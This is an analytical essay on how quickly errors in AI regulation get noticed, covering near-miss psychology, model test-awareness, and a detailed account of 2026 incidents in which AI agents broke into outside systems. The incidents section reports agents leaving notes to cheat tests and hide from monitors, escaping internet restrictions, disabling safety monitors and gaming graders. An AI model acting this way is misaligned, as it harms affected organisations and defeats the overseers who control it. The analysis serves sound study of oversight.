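The participants in the first study included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors. They judged a project manager on a space mission. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to success, others that they had led to failure, and others that only chance had prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission had failed.

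In the next experiments, participants took the risk themselves. They directed the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged, and students received payoffs that depended on the results. Everyone saw the same data about failures. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplement to the article, only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

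Dillon and Tinsley checked whether these participants had simply learned from the near misses that failure was less likely. That would have been reasonable, but it did not seem to explain their choices, because people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily rating failure as less probable. Both studies used simulated decisions, and a real agency has investigators and more time, but the NASA staff were judging the sort of decision they dealt with at work.

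What a near miss should do to an estimate of risk depends on what people already know. Take an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which works behind a safeguard. An official is unsure about both:

1. The agent attempts something dangerous in 10 percent of years if it is well made and in 50 percent if it is badly made. She thinks the two equally likely.
2. The safeguard fails to stop an attempt 10 percent of the time if it is strong and 50 percent if it is weak. Again she thinks the two equally likely.

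Her average estimates are 30 percent for an attempt and 30 percent for the safeguard failing, so she puts the chance of a disaster next year at 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent.

Now a year passes in which the agent makes one attempt and the safeguard stops it. The safeguard looks better, and by Bayes' rule its expected failure rate falls from 30 to 24 percent. But the agent looks worse, and the expected chance of an attempt rises from 30 to 43 percent. The chance of a disaster next year is now

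0.43 × 0.24 ≈ 10.5 percent.

If the official knew only that nobody had been hurt, the same rule would have her lower her estimate to 8 percent, so she would have been reassured by an event that should have worried her. With other starting beliefs, a near miss can be good news. If she had known from long experience exactly how often the agent made such attempts, she would have learned from a successful stop only that the safeguard worked.

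In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when a near miss makes people careful, using several hazards, including a hurricane threatening a household and a storm threatening an oil rig. People became complacent when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015) quoted the finding about complacency in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

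Motherboard's *how mistakes were made* recounts that NASA managers knew by 1977 that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets performed badly in the cold. Engineers found damaged seals after earlier launches and saw them as warnings, but managers at NASA and the contractor saw flights that had returned safely and classified the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning, and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

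*What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes a later study of NASA which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Organisations therefore have some control over whether near misses are recognised. When an AI company catches an agent trying to get around its restrictions, as companies did in 2026, it can truthfully record either that the safeguards held or that the agent tried to get around them, but the first is more pleasant to report.

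### Passing the test

Regulators can require tests instead of waiting for harm, but tests help only if they predict how a system will behave in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one that did not. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to use, among other things, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made sepsis easy to predict in old records, but on a ward the prediction is no longer needed once a doctor has written the prescription.

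Someone who understood the tool could have found this fault by reading the list of inputs. Large language models are harder to check because some can tell when they are being tested. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people did. This ability alone does not make a model dangerous, and test questions often look artificial. But a model may behave well in a test only because it can tell that it is being tested.

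Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, and 800 of them are recognisable as tests. If the model behaves differently in those 800, only the other 200 are informative, and the testers would not know which 200 they were. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the model's failure rate in use would then rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

Training can make AI risk harder to notice. Wentworth compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. They fix some of the errors, but they also write programs that fail without a message, so over time the screen looks better while the customers are worse off. He sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. The method corrects faults that the raters notice, but when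 they regularly overlook a fault, it rewards that fault along with the rest of the answer. He thinks the method is unusually bad because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies reward their staff for hiding problems all the time, and the world has survived. He answers that the problems often do come out, but usually after a disaster, and that no company has yet been able to cause a disaster that killed everyone. His argument does not show how much a given model hides. The raters catch many faults, and developers can test for others with methods not used in training.

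Even honest tests can miss a risk that nobody thinks to check for. Wentworth imagines a man who gets an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works, he shares the plans, and the world has clean power. He never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, so he never found out that it could. More trials of the generator would not have revealed the danger, because it worked properly as a generator.

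### Errors without a second try

Each of these dangers eventually comes to light, and people can then write the missing rule, though this doesn't undo any harm already done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that this approach fails for existential risks, meaning dangers that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humanity learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes by suffering many of them. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so he concluded that people have to foresee such risks and act before they have any experience of them.

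In terms of the five steps from a mistake to its correction, the trace of such an error is the event that destroys everyone who could act on it, so even a detection lag of zero would not help. The same argument applies to losses short of extinction that take away the means of repair, such as an attack on a hospital's computers that also destroys its backups.

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth reasons that if this works for advanced AI, people will probably fix the problems and survive. He concludes that anyone concerned with catastrophe should focus on cases where it fails because problems stay hidden, take decades to appear or come all at once in a system that suddenly becomes far more capable.

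The reasoning is sound as advice on what to prepare for, but it does not show how likely trial and error is to fail. Its critics also distinguish the claim that the first system able to cause an irreversible disaster has to be safe on the first attempt from the much stronger claim that nothing learned from weaker systems will help to make it safe. The second claim does not follow from the first. Engineers can sometimes turn a problem that allows one attempt into a smaller one that allows many, for instance by planting a known fault in a harmless model and checking whether their methods find it.

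*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) is sympathetic to gradual improvement. It examines whether careful steps could lead from a fairly powerful AI system that is more or less under control, and accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on, to a system that accepts correction in all situations. The essay still calls attempting this with a superintelligent system reckless and likely to fail, so even people who see some value in gradual improvement can doubt that it is enough.

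### The case for expecting early signs

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the picture of AI behind these worries. They consider it a "normal technology", comparable with electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. A new method has no effect until someone builds a product with it, and the product changes little until organisations rearrange their work. Electricity did not show up in factory productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

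In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They had studied about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They conclude that people will notice ordinary failures while the stakes are low. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down, and no one would put the same design in charge of a factory. In their view, an AI system that takes orders too literally would fail in this way long before it had any power, and the thought experiment of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips assumes that nobody checked.

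Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, was still in business. But the case shows that failures can bring quick consequences in an industry where everybody can see a crash.

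Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception a more serious concern than the paperclip machine. A deceptively aligned system appears to follow its developers' intentions during testing and early use, then acts harmfully once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception and set up several independent barriers against it.

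In case all this fails, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer measures that help whichever view of AI is right, such as better defences for important computer systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They do not want governments to choose policies by estimating the probability of a catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to base the estimate on.

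### Where gradual spread helps

Slow adoption helps most with failures that are moderately rare and easy to recognise. Suppose a product causes harm once in every 1,000 uses, and a regulator needs 30 days after the first case to act. The first case will come after about 1,000 uses however fast the product spreads. If people use it 1,000 times a day, it will harm about 30 more people before the regulator acts, and if they use it 100,000 times a day, it will harm about 3,000.

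The same holds for the sepsis tool. The company's validation did not reveal its defect, but doctors on the wards could see it plainly because they knew within hours or days whether a patient had sepsis. A hospital that introduced the tool on one ward would have learned nearly as much as one that introduced it everywhere. This is a strong point for the optimists, because in a great many uses of AI somebody will soon recognise a wrong answer.

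When a product's harm is slow to appear, the number of people exposed before the first cases depends on how fast the product is adopted and how long the delay is. If a tenth of the population takes up a product each year and the harm takes three years to appear, 30 percent of people will have been exposed by then. If it takes 20 years, everyone will have been exposed, most of them for more than a decade. Even gradual adoption can therefore expose many people before the harm is visible, as with leaded petrol, which spread at the pace of the car. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence early, partly because of cases like social media, and this advice does not depend on gradual spread.

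Near misses become more frequent as use grows, so gradual spread gives people more chances to notice a danger before it does damage. But Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that many people will feel safer after a near miss. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that organisations often fail to make the changes needed after near misses, sometimes because of bad leadership but also for basic psychological reasons. Slower spread also means a longer run of apparent successes before a disaster, and people can relax the rules a little after each one. All 24 space shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster in 1986 had returned.

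Reliable performance on small tasks is good evidence that a system won't make incompetent mistakes on large ones, because a system that misreads instructions will misread trivial ones too. It is weaker evidence about a system whose behaviour depends on the stakes or on whether anyone is watching. Kolt gives the example of a system that learns to save energy by shutting down water treatment plants when operators will not notice. Inspectors would always find the plants running. Testing the water downstream could reveal the shutdowns, but further inspections of the plants would only make people more confident that the system was working properly.

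Noticing the risk in time then depends on whether the tools for detecting deception improve faster than deception itself, and neither side can show that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that more research could settle whether the risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of striking the Earth in 2032 until they measured its path more precisely. One objection is that the risk from AI, unlike an asteroid's path, depends on decisions that thousands of companies and users have yet to make. In that respect it is more like the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect further observation to resolve.

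Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also assumes that people will start with the small matters. They found no case of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but they left military uses out of their analysis, and they say regulators might act too late if adoption is rapid. Companies racing each other may also accept errors that a patient buyer would not.

### Misuse and resilience

Gradual adoption offers hardly any protection against people who want to do harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs and economic growth but not their view of risk. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits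 on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim about slow change was about organisations. An attacker has no workforce to retrain or procedures to rewrite. Their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders and on resilience.

Some history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. But in the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also believe that an attacker who wants to use biological weapons still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene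 at those points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Resilience is the part of their answer that bears most directly on Bostrom's argument. It can turn a loss that would have been final into one that people survive and learn from, though it does not make the hidden danger visible. A hospital with offline backups, for example, can restore its data after an attack and improve its defences. But a defence has to fit the attack, and nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weakness that no one has thought of. General defences, such as backups, spare capacity and an independent press, help against more kinds of attack.

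Resilience has to exist before the shock, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on it underwhelming. They blame the number of agencies that have to cooperate and the many points at which someone can block a decision. A lack of resilience is also a latent risk. Until it is attacked, an unprotected hospital network runs as smoothly as a protected one and costs less, so an official who cuts the security budget will see only savings.

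Narayanan and Kapoor's two lines of defence can also conflict. A company that offers a model through its own website can release it in stages and withdraw it if problems appear. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. Hospitals may take ten years to adopt an application whose underlying model was available to every attacker within a day. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models because open release spreads defensive tools and keeps a few companies from becoming single points of failure. They acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about AI, so they advise governments to support such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

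## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about noticing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed cases in which their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. These cases are useful evidence about noticing, because companies and officials have published enough dates to work out how long each failure went unnoticed. They provide little evidence about how bad an AI failure could be, because the known damage was limited.

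When a company fails to contain its own models, nobody can ask which rule was missing until someone has noticed the failure. Any policy error behind it therefore takes at least as long to notice as the failure itself. Such a failure doesn't by itself show underregulation.

### Signs before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in closed environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI later reconstructed the sequence in a technical report:

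1. In May, agents that could not get files they needed began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and noticed forbidden internet access.
2. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
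3. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses that the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.
4. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave notes and reached the internet again.
5. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

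People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack began, but those who could have stopped the tests for good did not see what the signs meant. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' message board, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI resumed the tests after two days, which fits the finding that near misses tend to reassure people.

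Missing the signs may have made the later attack more likely. The agents that found the new route in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use, so the model may have learned the habit in the weeks when nobody stopped it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

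On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were attacking the company's own systems. Staff investigating the alarm on 20 July found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins after its own breach, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating that breach. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

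OpenAI would probably have found out without Hugging Face, since the alarm on 19 July was unrelated to Hugging Face's announcement and led staff to the stolen login details within a day. But the alarm went off only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of it from the police.

### Cases that companies found by looking back

The attack gave other companies a reason to check their own records. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

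The models had been playing a game in which they had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, they did. They broke into three real organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. In one incident a model published harmful software on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

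Anthropic took only a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for as long as three months. The evidence had been in its records from the start, but the incidents involved only 6 of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36 percent chance. Ordinary spot checks would most likely have missed the incidents, so Anthropic needed either a full search or monitoring during the tests.

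OpenAI conducted a larger review and found a breach in Australia. On 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines met a block on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got around it. OpenAI said that it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the later steps from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

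- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.
- The government told the public on 24 September.

OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the response had not been good enough and companies should warn those affected even when they have only partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information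 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Cases that reporters brought out

In May, a Google Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test that Irregular was running. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found on public websites in the other two. Google said the model had stopped each time it realised the systems were real.

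Anthropic told Irregular about three cases of its own on 27 July. Irregular reported a similar case to OpenAI on 29 July and told Google about one at the end of the month. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search prompted Irregular to check its records for its other clients too.

Google said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal asked. It confirmed the story on 18 September, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google had notified authorities. Its reason for staying silent was that no harm had been done. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. But the three companies had not invited the attempt, as a company offering a bug bounty does.

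The other case concerns a mostly dormant German wiki about programming. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers concluded that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

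OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the episode. It said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, largely as a research question to discuss in technical publications.

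### How long each case took

| Case | Event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | Public: 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the models |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: 24 September | Agency took the portal offline; government set up a taskforce |
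| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and reviewed its monitoring |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Irregular | End of July | Public: 18 September, through the press | Google notified authorities |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | About two months, including part of June | The wiki's moderators | Unknown | Public: early September, through the press | OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents |

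The lag consists of the time until the developer knew and the time it then took to tell anyone outside. Anthropic and Google gave only the month of the event, so their figures are ranges.

| Case | Days until the developer knew | Further days until it told the public or the government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 55 | 29 | 84 |
| Anthropic, earliest case | 85–114 | 6 | 91–120 |
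| Gemini | 61–91 | 49 | 110–140 |

The Medicare total covers the time up to the email of 10 September, and the public found out 14 days later. In Australian time the breach happened early on 19 June, so each Medicare figure measured from the breach is a day shorter.

In the three slow cases, more than half of the delay passed before the developer knew anything, so better disclosure would not have shortened that part. Under its new framework, as described in the Australian emails, OpenAI promises to report incidents publicly within 6 business days if they are ready to disclose and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. If the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would still have had until 28 August to report the Medicare breach, 71 days after the event instead of 84.

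### Who noticed, and why

The first person to notice was usually looking at records of the agents' own activity. The exceptions were Hugging Face, which had a security team, and the wiki's moderators, who could see strange pages appearing on a site where little else was happening.

A government body noticed one case first, during a test it was running itself. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model when the model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but he did not approve it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's government, by contrast, was the victim and missed the breach, and that its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

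Many of the year's discoveries followed from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI began its own large review after the attack, which uncovered the Medicare breach. The messages from Irregular came next. In all, the attack led to the discovery of at least eight intrusions that had already happened (three by Claude, three by Gemini, one at Medicare and the case that Irregular reported to OpenAI). If the agents had attacked a company less likely to notice, many of these incidents might still be unknown.

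After an incident was noticed, both the companies and the victims often had reasons to keep it quiet. On 18 September, the day after news of six other OpenAI incidents appeared, a minister's staff in Australia wondered whether OpenAI would make the Medicare breach public. The head of security at Services Australia replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the agency's consent. He may only have wanted time to repair the portal. But the public depends on one of the two parties to disclose a breach, and here both had something to lose by doing so.

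### What undiscovered cases would imply

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of them months after they happened. In one, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI found out in September. The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

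More recent incidents seem to have come out faster, but it is too early to compare them fairly with earlier ones. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes OpenAI's 20 October report that agents had disabled or weakened monitoring tools during internal coding work on 3 and 6 October, which gives lags of 17 and 14 days. OpenAI had extended its monitoring by then, which probably helped. But any October incident that was public by 20 October must have had a lag of less than three weeks, however slow detection usually is. A list of June's incidents drawn up at the end of June would have left out the Medicare breach and the wallet. A fair comparison must also count the October incidents that surface in winter.

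METR, which evaluates AI models, compiles its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly from what companies publish. It says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The Decoder puts the number METR has documented at 44, so the true total is at least that.

Two independent reviews of the same records would allow an estimate. Suppose the first review finds 10 incidents, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second review caught 4 of the first one's 10, so it probably catches about 40 percent of all incidents. Its own 8 then imply about

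8 / 0.4 = 20

incidents in total. The two reviews together found 14, so about 6 are missing. If both reviews tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, the true number is higher. Anthropic has discussed an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts, and a comparison of this kind would be one use for it.

Victims are a poor second check. Of the three organisations whose response to a breach is known from the companies' reviews (Services Australia and the two that Anthropic reached), none had noticed the breach. Three cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice, since even if they noticed 63 percent of intrusions, all three would miss theirs about one time in twenty. The sample is also skewed towards intrusions that victims missed, because one that a victim catches and traces quickly doesn't need a developer's review to expose it.

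Misconduct that developers are slow to notice can also make later misconduct more likely. When one OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission, the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose essay on the incidents Forlini quotes, thinks scoring programs reward any cheating they overlook, much as Wentworth fears human raters do.

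### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, within a day of making the connection to Hugging Face. It shut down the family of models involved by 23 July and ended all training of the main one on 25 July. In August it paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, Axios reported. After another agent evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

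OpenAI now monitors all training and testing, and blocks models from the live internet during both. The week before the Australian hearing, it said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at more than 500,000 US dollars a day, to review some 50 petabytes of past data. Its technical report says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the July attack as unsafe. If so, the company already had a tool that could have detected the attack but had not applied it to research.

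Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review began. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check more closely on the firms that run its tests. It admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

The companies made these corrections quickly and lost money and time by doing so. But a company can undo its own correction as easily as it made it. OpenAI had already restarted the July tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. A pause also doesn't show whether competitors have the same weakness, and they may have had no incident to alert them to it.

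### What governments did

Australia went furthest in responding to an incident of its own. It set up a taskforce, started a forensic investigation and asked whether the breach had broken the law. Its parliament questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and both said they would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents. The government is considering a reporting requirement and plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, so the law would come at least six months after the breach. Services Australia acted faster, taking the portal offline within hours of confirming the weakness.

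After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act does have a reporting requirement, and the European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

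The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it was apparently not a response to the attack. The FTC may still use the incidents as evidence. President Trump has urged the industry to police itself, and in late September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

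Officials reacted within days or weeks of learning about an incident, mostly by starting inquiries. These inquiries may not lead to good rules. A rule that results from an inquiry into one breach may suit only that breach, and the companies that took part in the hearings have their own views on what the rule should contain.

### Was it a warning shot?

People who study AI risk use "warning shot" for a failure serious enough to alert everyone to a larger danger but mild enough to leave time to act. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) applied the term to the Hugging Face attack. A warning shot works only if people notice it, understand the larger danger and change something before the next failure.

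On the optimistic reading, the failures came to light while the damage was still small, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of ordinary AI failures. In the worst of Anthropic's three incidents, a model reached a database with a few hundred rows of real data. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" (in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). One company's disclosure led others to search their records within days, although no law required them to. The newest of the Anthropic models involved stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one carried on. Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

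Critics point out that the incidents were noticed late and by luck. OpenAI's staff had seen signs in May. Google and OpenAI did not disclose cases they knew of until reporters asked. Even the independent review of the Hugging Face attack was limited. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the terms, and the review covered about one week of activity and left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that evaluators who depend on a company's permission for access have to think about keeping its goodwill. He also doubts that the next failure will be as easy to recover from, because the systems will be more capable.

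Companies disclosed some failures that left no traces on other people's systems, so the claim by some critics that only failures with such traces came to light is too strong. OpenAI's October reports include agents that tampered with the company's own monitoring, and an automated grader that tried to file fraudulent reports about a test. METR's list includes 21 incidents that Anthropic had described in the technical documents for its models. But nearly all the failures that brought in journalists, parliaments and police had affected someone outside the company, and a failure inside a company reaches the public only if the company publishes it.

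The two sides mostly agree about the events but disagree about whether the next serious failure will leave evidence as readable as this year's. In several of these cases, investigators could read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning steps it writes down as it works, including passages written before it acted about whether the action was ethical. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and found that its chain of thought reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A review like Anthropic's would then find fewer incidents even if the models behaved no better, and the lower count would look like progress.

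## Which error sends the clearer and earlier signal

In the slow cases of 2026, three to five months passed before the public or a government heard about an AI break-in. Congress took 17 years to hold hearings on the drug lag. A government cannot judge from these delays alone which mistake to fear more, because an error fixed within months may do more damage than one that does a little each year for decades. Comparing the two errors requires a measure that combines the size of the damage with the speed of correction.

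### The expected loss from each error

Suppose a needless rule costs society c a year, and its correction rate is λ (lambda). On average the rule lasts 1/λ years, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The expected loss is the yearly cost times the expected number of years:

c/λ.

If c is 10 (in millions of dollars, say) and λ is 0.1, the rule lasts ten years on average and costs 100.

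Underregulation can end in two ways. People may notice the gap and pass the missing rule, which happens at rate μ. Or a catastrophe of size K may strike first, at rate h, after which everyone sees the need for the rule. The error ends at a combined rate of μ + h per year, so it lasts 1/(μ + h) years on average. If it does everyday harm of d per year until then, the total everyday harm averages d/(μ + h).

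The chance that the catastrophe comes before the correction is its share of the combined rate, h/(μ + h). If correction has 50 chances in 100 each year and catastrophe has 1, the catastrophe comes first in 1 case out of 51. The whole expected loss is therefore

d/(μ + h) + K × h/(μ + h).

Let d be 5, μ be 0.5 and h be 0.01. The gap lasts just under two years and does 9.8 of everyday harm, about a tenth of what the needless rule costs. The possible catastrophe adds K/51. The two errors cost the same when

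(5 + 0.01 × K) / 0.51 = 100,

which gives K = 4,600, or 460 years' worth of the needless rule's cost. If the worst case is smaller than that, overregulation is the more expensive error. Changing one number at a time shows how much the answer depends on noticing:

| Change | Expected loss from overregulation | K at which the errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4,600 |
| People notice underregulation half as fast (μ = 0.25) | 100 | 2,100 |
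| People notice overregulation twice as fast (λ = 0.2) | 50 | 2,050 |
| The catastrophe is ten times rarer (h = 0.001) | 100 | 45,100 |

These formulas give a loss in thirty years the same weight as a loss today. Discounting future losses at 5 percent a year would lower the break-even K from 4,600 to about 3,200, because the losses from the needless rule continue further into the future.

A government must also weight the losses from overregulation (passing a needless rule) and underregulation (rejecting a needed one) by the probability of each error. With the original numbers and a K of 1,000, the loss is 29 from underregulation and 100 from overregulation, so the government should pass the rule only if it thinks the rule is more than 77 percent likely to be needed. With a K of 10,000, the loss from underregulation rises to 206, and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

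### Rates that do not stay constant

The formulas use the same correction rate for every needless rule. Suppose half of these rules have a rate of 0.18 because someone can point to a missing product, and the other half have a rate of 0.02 because nobody can. The average rate is still 0.1, but the average loss is 278 instead of 100, and the half that is hard to notice accounts for nine tenths of it. The same holds for missing rules, so how quickly people notice a typical error is a poor guide to total damage.

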